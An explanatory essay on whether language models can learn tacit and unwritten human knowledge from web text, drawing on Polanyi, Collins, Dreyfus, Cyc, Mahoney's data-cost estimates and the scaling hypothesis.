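# Can language models learn from web text what people know but do not write down?

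## What tacit knowledge is and what a language model learns from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Many people would like to turn these models into general assistants that can do most of the tasks a person might give a capable human helper. Such an assistant would need to know how people do their work, how an economy works and what people want. Much of this knowledge is not in any book or on any website. Cooks, nurses and warehouse managers have such knowledge, and newcomers learn it mostly by working next to them.

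Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words, or has never needed to. Some writers think the internet contains only a tiny part of what a general assistant would need, while others think text contains enough traces of the rest for a model to infer it. Both sides draw on an older literature about tacit knowledge.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), starts from skills. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small muscular acts, but she may not know what they are, or may be quite wrong about them. She relies on these acts while attending to the ride, and she rides worse if she attends to them one by one.

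Polanyi found the same thing in perception. Most people can recognize a friend at a glance, yet any description they give of the friend's face would fit millions of others. British police at the time let witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, but used the picture as only one clue among others. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to see patients to learn what those symptoms look like.

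Polanyi argued that teachers can teach a skill they cannot fully put into words. In his account, a teacher's instructions work only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and through that effort the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. The reader of a written manual has to discover what it leaves out in the same way.

The formula blurs the distinction between what people *do not* tell and what they *cannot* tell. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades watching scientists learn techniques from one another. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from putting it into words.

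**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell but don't. An expert explaining a job may leave out a trivial but essential step because he assumes everybody knows it, because he is keeping it secret, or because nobody has noticed that it matters. Collins followed a physicist building a type of laser who knew that certain electrical leads had to be "short". He made them short by his own standards, but the laser did not work. People in the field only later understood why the leads had to be short and specified a length of eight inches or less. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins described this kind of knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason".

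**Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, as when someone balances on a bicycle. Polanyi wrote down a rule for this. To correct a lean, the rider should steer a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. No human rider can use the rule, because the bicycle falls over too quickly. Collins imagined cycling on a small asteroid with hardly any gravity, where a rider would tip slowly enough to consult a booklet. A machine that calculates fast enough could use the rule on Earth.

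**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living in that society. For example, someone riding a bicycle through traffic has to know when to catch a driver's eye and how much room to expect, and both differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. On a visit to China in 2005, Collins saw drivers begin a left turn by moving into the oncoming lane, while the cars coming towards them made room. His description is clear, but nobody could drive there safely after only reading it. A rule such as "don't get too close" needs a further rule about what counts as too close, and so on without end. Collins thought people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but he could not foresee how anyone would do so for the collective kind.

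One activity usually involves all three kinds, and they feel much the same to the learner. Not everyone accepts Collins's account of the bodily kind, either. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, and not just too voluminous. Its main evidence is the failure of expert systems, programs for which engineers spent decades trying to turn specialists' knowledge into explicit rules. That evidence seems to me​thodologically thin: it establishes that experts could not state their rules, which Collins's account would predict as well. On either view, nobody should expect to find the knowledge in text as a list of rules. (The philosopher Martin Davies gave "tacit knowledge" a narrower technical definition, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies to language models.)

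### Tacit is not the same as unwritten

Unwritten knowledge is everything people know that isn't in any accessible text, whether or not somebody could write it down. An employee could type out in a minute which supplier tends to deliver late, where the stopcock is, or why the firm dropped a product last spring. But perhaps nobody has, or the only record is an email that no outsider can read. Much of what the economist Friedrich Hayek called local knowledge, the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, is of this sort.

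People often confuse the two ideas, but only tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and in Collins's scheme the relational kind is only slightly hard. In his example of how the categories can overlap, an old warehouseman can walk straight to any part in the store but could not list where everything is. The company could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, and whether it does depends largely on cost. Even with relational knowledge, Collins added, people can make any single piece explicit but not all of it at once, because there will always be new secrets, wrong guesses about what the other person knows, and details whose importance nobody has yet noticed.

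Tacit knowledge can also appear throughout written text. Fluent speakers of English cannot state most of the grammar they follow, yet nearly every page they write follows it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models write fluently because almost everyone whose text they learn from is fluent. He also calls it a common mistake to confuse what is on the internet with the sum of human knowledge.

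In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape mostly in talk within small groups of experts, which language models do not or cannot access. They rely on an earlier study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. Although its author was a physics professor and one respondent called it professionally done, the physicists recognised it as fringe science and declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the paper's style seemed wrong to them, and the journal and its authors seemed mainly to cite each other.

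This case involved only one paper and a small group. Once Collins asked, most of the reasons could be written down in a line each, so a good part of this knowledge had simply not been written down. The threshold remained hard to state, such as how much mutual citation is too much.

### Writing common sense down by hand

AI researchers ran into the problem long before language models existed. From the 1950s, many of them tried to produce intelligence by giving computers facts and rules for combining them. By the 1970s, their programs could do impressive things in narrow settings but could not follow a children's story, because they lacked the background that a four-year-old brings to it.

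The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting trouble for artificial intelligence since 1965. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that common sense consists largely of know-how for dealing with things and people, not the huge store of facts that researchers had taken it to be. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies, a person who receives a gift must later give something different in return, and handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. Members of these societies judge what to give and when by feel, without looking it up, and someone who is really good at it can invent a new kind of gift that everyone then recognises as right. Dreyfus also pointed out that the more facts a program stored, the longer it took to find the relevant ones, whereas people who know more about a situation generally find it easier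 to bring the right thing to mind.

The most determined attempt to prove this view wrong was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write common sense down by hand. In *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat said he had asked about half a dozen leading researchers how many rules it would take to cover what people expect any stranger to know. One started from how many things a child can store in long-term memory by age ten. Another multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of rules needed for each. A third counted the statements in a short encyclopedia article about grebes, a kind of waterfowl, and scaled up. They all got about a million, which looked like a century or so of work for one person, or a few years for a team.

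The estimates for Cyc were too low by at least a factor of ten. It needed tens of millions of rules, such as "if you turn a full coffee cup upside down, the coffee falls out", and took thousands of person-years. By the time of the interview, Lenat thought the common-sense part was nearly done.

Lenat's staff looked for the rules by studying what he called the white space of a text, the things the writer assumed the reader would fill in. For example, someone who reads that Fred Smith robbed a bank, and in the next sentence that he got twenty years in prison, fills in an arrest, a trial and a verdict. The method used ordinary writing as evidence about unwritten knowledge, but the reading had to be done by a person who already had that knowledge.

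Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, is a possible example of someone who got common sense from text without bringing much to it. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common-sense knowledge from books that other people read to her. After a television programme on the dispute presented her case, Dreyfus replied that she also had a body, feelings and long practice in dealing with people, and that these may be what allowed her to learn from the books. His reply is fair, so her case cannot settle whether a program that starts with none of these could learn common sense from text.

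Dreyfus, however, aimed his argument at hand-written rules. He distinguished these from neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples that a designer supplies. He doubted that networks would generalise well enough, but he did not claim to have shown that they couldn't. Language models are neural networks, so his argument against rules does not automatically apply to them.

### Pretraining and post-training

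Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather a very large collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

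If some understanding of how trials follow arrests would improve the model's predictions, training favours weights that have the same effect on those predictions, even if no sentence in the collection explains the connection. But training cannot pick up knowledge that makes no difference to any text in the collection.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one such model in unusual detail. The company pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other material, some of it licensed, and tried to exclude anything written by AI. It trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens with more weight on science, mathematics and code. The company says this training gives a model broad knowledge but does not determine how it should behave or enable it to carry out long tasks.

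Those things come from post-training, which can use several kinds of signal:

- Demonstrations are examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate.
- Ratings come from people, or other models, who compare answers. Developers often use the human choices to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like an output, and then adjust the language model towards higher scores.
- Checkable tasks include mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones.

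Ratings matter particularly for tacit knowledge because a rater can prefer one answer to another without being able to explain why. Collins describes this human feedback as a kind of late socialisation for a system that had no childhood.

Developers have also broadened the data they train models on. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese model whose post-training included practice in real and simulated environments and a large set of synthesised examples of a model using tools. Its successor, described in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), learned from text and images together from pretraining onwards. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic (2026) describes the text and images it collected from online sources as one portion of the training data for Claude Opus 5.

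No leading model of 2026 can show by itself what web text teaches, because other training sources also shape what it does. If a model judges well what a household wants, it may have learned this from raters or private data. A failure is somewhat more informative, since it means that web text and all the additions together were not enough, though the model could also have learned something that post-training did not bring out.

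### Where the views divide

People in this debate disagree on three questions. The first is how much of what a general assistant needs is missing from text. The answer depends a good deal on whether one counts every fact about every workplace or only what a competent newcomer would have to bring. The second is whether a model can infer the missing part from what people did write, as a reader infers Fred Smith's trial. Someone can think that nearly everything is missing and still think a model can infer it. The third is whether, where inference fails, anyone can collect the knowledge another way, for example by recording people at work or asking them to choose between answers, and whether that would be worth the cost.

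## The view that the internet holds under one percent of what is needed

People who think web text is far too small a source for a general assistant sometimes claim that the internet holds less than one percent of the knowledge required. It is unclear who first gave this figure, and no derivation is known. Similar figures appear in writing about knowledge management, the practice of keeping track of what a firm's staff know. In KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management*, for example, an industry analyst reasons from the premise that 95% of knowledge is tacit. The closest thing to a calculation is an estimate by Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who has worked on text prediction since the late 1990s. His estimate allows at least a crude test of the one-percent figure.

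### What never reached the web

The case for the view is strongest where people know valuable things that nobody has written down. Aeon's *Holes in the web*, by a researcher at Cornell University, gives the example of the Neerugantis, a community that managed a chain of lakes in Bengaluru for centuries. They controlled the flow of water, cleared silt from the channels and told farmers which crops would suit that year's rains. The city later turned to distant dams and boreholes, and it now runs short of water in March and floods in May. People trying to restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice, because the elders' knowledge exists only in speech and in their own language. An architect who revives traditional building methods told the researcher that he had missed his chance to learn how to make one kind of limestone-based brick, because the last artisan who knew had died.

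Some languages barely appear online. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages that many developers draw on for training, is 44% English. Hindi makes up 0.2%, although about 7.5% of the world's people speak it, and Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04%. Per speaker, the archive has about 80 times as much English as Hindi. That probably exaggerates the gap in knowledge, since a Hindi-speaking engineer may well write up her work in English, but not for things that people discuss only in Hindi.

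Much of what people know in rich countries is also missing from the public web. A journalist argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that much economically important knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. Rocket companies know a great deal about designing rockets, so he expects the best AI for designing them to come from a rocket company or a partnership with one.

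People also write little. In *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that they have since revised, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. Spread over about five billion internet users, that is between 29,000 and 80,000 words each, which an ordinary speaker would say in three to nine hours. Much of what people write is also out of reach. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms and instant-messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion for the part of the web that search engines index. They doubt that developers could use much of the private text, because of privacy law, its lower quality and the number of rival companies that hold it.

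Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues that current generative AI cannot capture tacit knowledge because it is built on past documented data. This argument is incomplete, because a model might be able to infer some of what the documents leave out.

### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

Mahoney's doubts about the power of text are surprising given his earlier work. By his own account, he proposed in 1999 that a program only needed to predict text to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation. In 2000 he wrote the first text compressor based on a neural network that ran fast enough for practical use. Compression and prediction are closely related, because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only the parts it fails to predict.

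In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, which is eight or nine years of the world's economic output. Most of the money would go towards collecting one gigabit (a billion bits) of knowledge from each person at the speed people can speak or type. He had already compared writing the software for a worldwide AI network, in 2011, to writing the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the standards behind the web, which took one person six weeks. He thought supplying the knowledge would be more like building the web itself.

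This is a reconstruction of the sum, and Mahoney's own working may have differed. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mahoney (2005) cites an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that written English carries about one bit per character. Shannon based it on how well people can guess the next letter of a text. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, produces 900 characters a minute, or about 15 bits a second. At that rate, a billion bits takes about 67 million seconds, which is roughly 18,500 hours, or nine years of full-time work. A quadrillion dollars divided among eight billion people is $125,000 each, or about $7 for each of those hours.

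So the estimate describes paying everyone on Earth a low wage to talk for nine years. The hourly rate is reasonable. For comparison, Villalobos and colleagues considered hiring ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, which would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 29 billion hours of typing, so the wage is again $7 an hour or more. Villalobos and colleagues judged even this too expensive for general pretraining, and Mahoney's interviews would yield about 19,000 times as many words.

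It is doubtful that everyone would need to state everything they know, because billions of people would each explain that water is wet and that shops charge for goods. The interviews would also miss most bodily tacit knowledge, since nine years of talk would not convey how a cyclist keeps her balance.

### Setting the web against everyone's memory

The one-percent claim can be tested in the same units. In an update under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about four characters long, so at one bit per character it carries about four bits, and the whole stock comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Eight billion people with a billion bits each hold 8 × 10¹⁸ bits. The text amounts to 0.015% of that, far below one percent. Adding closed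 platforms and private messages would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion tokens and raise the share to only 0.16%.

But this counts the same knowledge over and over. If a hundred people know how to reset a certain machine, the world contains that knowledge once, and each of them should get credit for a hundredth of it. What matters is how much each person adds to the total after this correction. Nobody has measured it, and the answer depends on it almost entirely:

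| Share of a person's billion bits that is new to the total | Distinct knowledge in all heads | Public text as a share of it | Interview time per person | Total cost at Mahoney's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 × 10¹⁸ bits | 0.015% | 18,500 hours | $1 quadrillion |
| 10% | 8 × 10¹⁷ bits | 0.15% | 1,850 hours | $100 trillion |
| 1% | 8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 1.5% | 185 hours | $10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15% | 18.5 hours | $1 trillion |

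The last two columns assume that interviewers could tell in advance what each person knows that others don't. In practice they would waste a lot of time finding out.

The claim holds if the average person adds more than about 15 million bits, or 1.5% of the billion. To supply that much, someone would have to talk for about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and say only things that nobody could have learned from anyone else. If every piece of knowledge had the same number of holders, the claim would hold when that number was below about 67. The internet therefore holds under one percent if most knowledge belongs to groups the size of a small workshop, but it could hold a good deal more if most belongs to groups the size of a profession.

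One study cited in the Aeon essay looked at medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, and found that more than 75% of 12,495 distinct uses were known in only one local language. This suggests that different language communities share little of this knowledge. The study does not show how many people within a community know each use, which might be two healers or most of the village. The researchers could also count these uses only because somebody had recorded them.

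An ordinary person could probably fill seven weeks with things that nobody else knows, if memories count, such as the houses they have lived in, old quarrels and what an aunt said at a wedding. The one-percent claim may therefore be true of the total of what people know. It is much less clear that it is true of the knowledge people use in their work, because colleagues and competitors share so much of it.

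The figure for text also has problems. The 300 trillion tokens allow for training on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues say increased their estimate by a factor of two to five. Without the repeats, about 60 to 150 trillion tokens remain, and the text's share in every row of the table falls proportionally. The group's 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. It grew about thirtyfold in two years, mainly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, and that models benefit from training on the same text repeatedly.

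Web pages also repeat one another. The journalist at Understanding AI imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks would give her many more words but hardly any more physics. Counting four bits per token treats the two-hundredth explanation of Newton's laws as if it were the first. A careful comparison would remove the overlap from both the web text and people's knowledge, and nobody has measured that overlap either. A result of 15% would mean only that the web was big enough to hold 15% of what people know, and its contents could cover much less.

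### How much one person knows

Mahoney's billion bits come from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated the size of human long-term memory in 1986. Mahoney (2009) explains in *The Jaguar Supercomputer* that Landauer relied on tests of how well people recalled words, pictures, numbers and music. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so his estimate amounts to remembering one bit a second for that long.

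Mahoney assumed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stored about 0.15 bits, as a connection in a simple artificial network can, the brain would hold about 150,000 times Landauer's figure. Mahoney said he could not explain all of the difference. He suggested that the brain stores things redundantly to protect against damage, that it needs thousands of cells to turn on-off signals into a smooth movement, and that recall tests miss what people learn about seeing edges, shapes and motion. If recall tests do miss this, Landauer's figure leaves out part of what people learn through their senses, which they would find very hard to describe in an interview anyway.

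A more recent estimate falls in between. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts an adult brain at no more than about 10 gigabytes, around 100 billion bits, or a hundred times Landauer's figure. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of information that a language model of 2022 also contained, such as grammar, vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip. He thinks this would compress to about ten billion bits, and he multiplies by ten to cover the rest. As a cross-check, he notes that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to 10 gigabytes, which seems to him a little high if anything. He presents all these as rough estimates and lists the possibility that his argument about memory is "deeply confused" among the main ways he could be wrong. Using his estimate here is also somewhat circular, because it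 takes language models as the yardstick for what people know and so can't give an independent measure of what the models lack.

With Byrnes's figure in place of Landauer's, public text falls to 0.00015% of what everyone knows, before any correction for overlap. Interviewing one person at 15 bits a second would take more than 200 years without a break. But for the one-percent claim to hold, the average person still has to add about 15 million bits, whatever the total size of a memory. The choice between the two figures therefore matters less than it first seems, though a larger memory makes it easier to believe that people have that much to add.

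Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, compares how much data children and language models take in. In a calculation he publicised in 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Over that time, two million optic nerve fibres have each carried about ten bytes a second, giving the child around 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data. A large language model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes a token, so the child had taken in about fifty times as much data.

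This is a good reason to think that children learn a lot from sources other than text, but it is weaker evidence of how much knowledge text lacks. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and even at Byrnes's generous rate a person keeps less than one bit in a million of LeCun's stream. Madeleine, the blind woman Dreyfus discussed, acquired common sense without sight, though she had her other senses and the company of other people.

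### Bits are a poor measure of need

Bits measure how hard information is to guess, not how much it matters. A random twenty-digit number contains about 66 bits, while the answer to whether a patient is allergic to penicillin contains at most one. For someone who wants help with their accounts, most of what people could say in seven weeks of talking about their own lives would be more like the random number, hard to guess but of little use.

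Some of it would also be wrong. The Cornell researcher's father had a tumour on his tongue, and he avoided surgery and secretly took a herbal mixture from a traditional doctor. The tumour shrank and then disappeared. The researcher finds it hard to believe that the herbs were responsible, and one case can't show whether they were. Mahoney's interviewers would pay the same rate for the father's belief whether or not it was true.

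The knowledge that an assistant needs most could also be small. Douglas Lenat's team ended up with tens of millions of rules in Cyc, their attempt to write common sense down by hand. At about sixty characters a rule, that is a few billion bits, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the public stock of text. If Dreyfus was right, such rules don't really capture common sense. But if they come anywhere close, a model could lack only this small part of what people know and still be useless in a kitchen, or lack 99.9% of what people know and be a very good assistant.

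The one-percent claim also tends to mix two different goals. Mahoney was estimating the cost of automating all human labour, for which the details of every job might matter. Even for that goal, his argument for needing a billion bits per person was about reproducing a particular individual's behaviour. If people's behaviour can differ by a billion bits, specifying one person's behaviour takes at least that many. When asked about this in 2009, he conceded that producing a brain, rather than a copy of a particular one, might take fewer.

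An assistant for one household or office is a smaller goal again. Any human who does such a job does it with one head. On Landauer's figure, public text is more than a million times larger than the contents of that head, and on Byrnes's it is about 12,000 times larger. So it is hard to see how sheer volume could be what stops a model from doing any single job. (Automating the whole economy is different, because the number of jobs and workplaces is so large.)

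A new employee usually knows nothing about the particular office. Colleagues who explained things without a pause for a forty-hour week would pass on about two million bits, a fifth of one percent of what Landauer estimated a person remembers. The newcomer also learns by watching and trying things out, but a few weeks are often enough to learn the job because he already has the background to make sense of what he hears and sees. A model with the same background could also ask its user where the stopcock is, without needing to know where everyone else's is.

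The view is more convincing when applied to particular gaps. If the only person who could make a certain brick never explained how to anyone who wrote it down, 300 trillion tokens may be no more help than 300 million. We can't tell from a percentage of all human knowledge how many jobs depend on such gaps.

### Goertzel's reply

In February 2019, Mahoney told other researchers interested in human-level AI that collecting human knowledge was one of the obstacles, because people can communicate at only about 150 words a minute. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, replied that this obviously made no sense. Face-recognition systems had learned much faster by taking in many photographs at once. He said that once computers could process language well enough, they could pick up a lot of knowledge by reading the web, without anyone having to type it in.

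Others had started from a similar assumption. In *Google Founder*, Mahoney (2007) took part in a discussion of a talk by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about solving artificial intelligence by brute force. A speaker quoted there, apparently Page, treated the idea that everything is on the web as "a pretty close approximation".

Goertzel has turned out to be right about knowledge that people have already written down, because the speed of human speech does not limit learning from existing text. Microsoft AI pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person speaking at Mahoney's rate about 300,000 years to read aloud. But Goertzel expected computers to master language before they read the web, and language models instead mastered language by reading. Mahoney's 1999 idea that researchers should work on text prediction was closer to what happened.

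Goertzel did not address knowledge that nobody has written down. The photographs in his example already existed, as web pages do. For his answer to apply to the Neeruganti elders too, a model would have to work out what they know from what other people have written about lakes, silt and crops. Mahoney still stood by his estimate in 2025. He suggested that AI's lack of a noticeable effect on the job market might have made the point obvious, although employment can be slow to change for many other reasons.

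## The view that text carries enough traces to infer the rest

Goertzel's reply to Mahoney left open whether reading can supply unwritten knowledge, and some researchers argue that it can supply much of it. They reason that people's knowledge affects what they write even when they never state it, so a model that predicts their sentences well enough will learn some version of that knowledge. On this view, training does automatically what Lenat's staff did by hand for Cyc, starting from a network with no common sense.

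### How predicting a complaint can teach a rule

Suppose that in a story, Tom carries in a leg of lamb at dinner. Ruth puts down her fork and says, "It smells wonderful, Tom, but I did mention that I don't eat". The model then has to give a probability to every possible next word.

A model that has learned only which words often follow "I don't eat" might give "meat" a probability of 0.2 (the figures here are invented) and spread the rest over words such as "breakfast", "much" and "out". A model whose weights connect the lamb with Ruth's reluctance might give "meat" 0.8. If the next word is "meat", the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, for the first model and −log 0.8, or about 0.2, for the second. Training therefore pushes the first model towards the second.

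Ruth's next words depend on a less obvious rule, which is that in many places guests play down a complaint about food, because the host has gone to some trouble and will be embarrassed to have forgotten. She will probably tell Tom not to worry and say that she'll be happy with the potatoes. Nobody in the story explains the rule, but it also affects Tom's apology and the way another guest changes the subject. Outside the story, it affects advice columns, film scripts and angry posts about in-laws. A model could learn a separate pattern for each kind of passage. But if it uses one set of weights to apply the rule in all of them, those weights lower the penalty in many places at once, and training on a varied enough collection tends to favour them.

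The same example shows where the mechanism stops working. Tom can tell when lamb is done by pressing it with his thumb. In the story he presses it, nods and takes it out of the oven. A model can predict that sentence without representing how the meat felt, because the author would have written the same words if it had felt slightly firmer. If Tom misjudged the meat and somebody remarked on the result, the text would change, but the remark would still reveal little about what he should have felt.

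### The last fraction of a bit

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, set out the argument at length soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He measures a model's error in bits per character, which is also the space a compression program using the model's predictions would need for each character. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, although the model may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson. People guessing the next letter of a text reach about 0.7, near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3.

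Branwen argues that the last improvements in a model's predictions are the ones that require understanding. In one of his examples, a 73-character sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" needs one extra bit, or only 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it hardly changes the average number of bits per character. If a character is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, the effect on the average is even smaller. In his view, the remaining gap between a model and a person contains everything the model still gets wrong, including what a dozen schemers at a dinner table are each trying to achieve.

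A model that closed the gap would therefore have learned a great deal that nobody wrote down. But learning any one of these things reduces a model's error only slightly, and memorising more names and dates can often reduce it just as much. Branwen gave this as one of his reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text in existence for the subtle signals to stand out, or a model might keep absorbing facts and never learn anything deeper.

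Branwen came to think that larger networks would solve the problem. A small network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. It can't memorise every sum on the web, so with enough data the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them. The strong scaling hypothesis extends this reasoning to everything else. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at large scale, they need only train bigger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to predict that data. Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

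Models have improved greatly since 2020, so Branwen was right that the approach had a long way to go. Their progress is weaker evidence that text alone can teach unwritten knowledge, because developers have also trained models on images, human ratings and checkable tasks. Addition is also a favourable case, because the web is full of worked sums, whereas very few passages depend on how firm a leg of lamb feels.

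### Two routes for social knowledge

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, describe two routes by which knowledge of human behaviour gets into a model. One runs through published social science. Researchers observe people, work out a theory and publish it, and the model learns from what they wrote. An economics textbook might contain the condition

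∂/∂*p* (*u*(*x*\*) − *px*\*) < 0,

where *p* is the price, *x*\* is the amount a buyer chooses and *u*(*x*\*) is what that amount is worth to her. It means that a higher price leaves her worse off.

The other source is ordinary writing, where people show the behaviour without stating a rule. In the Book of Amos, the prophet denounces grain merchants who give short measure and overcharge. His complaint makes sense only if buyers want more grain for less money. A verse in Proverbs describes a buyer who insists that the goods are bad, then leaves and boasts about his purchase. Economists call such unreliable statements "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel published a formal theory of them in 1982, but the proverb's writer had simply watched people bargain. Online reviews and records of negotiations now provide far more material of this kind.

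Published research codifies what people know, but a model can't learn from it anything that researchers have never studied. The argument about traces depends instead on ordinary writing. It is often hard to tell which of these sources a model's answer came from, since the model may be repeating a published result. Horton and colleagues vary the wording and details of their experiments partly for this reason. They are confident that models have absorbed social knowledge that no academic ever wrote down, but they accept that one might doubt whether a model could represent physics that nobody has yet theorised. This distinction is reasonable, because people's motives directly shape what they write, while the behaviour of electrons does not.

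Bargaining is also an unusually good case for this view, because people do most of it in words and a transcript preserves much of what happened. By contrast, when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is about to get worse, the only written trace may be a note that the nurse called a doctor.

### What it would mean for a network to hold a rule

If a model has inferred a rule from scattered passages, something inside it must do the work of that rule across many different sentences. Davies's narrower definition of tacit knowledge, from 1990, sets conditions for this, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* argues that language models can meet them. The paper explains the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

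- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs have to stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- **Causal systematicity:** one internal mechanism has to produce the answer for all the sentences that depend on the same fact. A network that has memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately fails, even if all its answers are right.
- **Syntactic structure:** those sentences have to share some property inside the network that brings the mechanism into play, such as a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower.

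Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations would fail on syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is common to both. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* proposes that similar patterns are enough. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, which can lead the network to process them in similar ways.

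The evidence for causal systematicity comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as it should if one mechanism produces all the model's sentences about the tower's location. Such interventions also help with an objection from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which of several rules a speaker was following if they all fitted the speaker's behaviour. With a network, an experimenter can change one part and see which answers change. But another group later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the mechanism is.

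Polanyi was concerned with what people can do but cannot put into words. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge concern how a system stores and uses a rule, whether or not anyone can state it. A network can meet these conditions in knowing where the Eiffel Tower is, a fact that countless web pages state. So the argument does not show that models have anything like a cyclist's skill, or that they have inferred anything unwritten. It does suggest that training on prediction can produce more than a store of separate sentences, which must be true if models infer from traces.

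### What writers leave out

Traces can also mislead, because people tend to leave out what is obvious and write about what is unusual. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described this reporting bias in 2013, pointed out that text mentions murders more often than blinks. In another common example, people write about black sheep because they stand out, but seldom mention that a sheep is white. A program that judged the colour of sheep by counting phrases could conclude that most are black.

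Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested several language models in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020) and found them better than simple phrase counts at recognising ordinary events and properties that people rarely mention. However, the models also overestimated how likely very rare ones were, which made part of the reporting bias worse.

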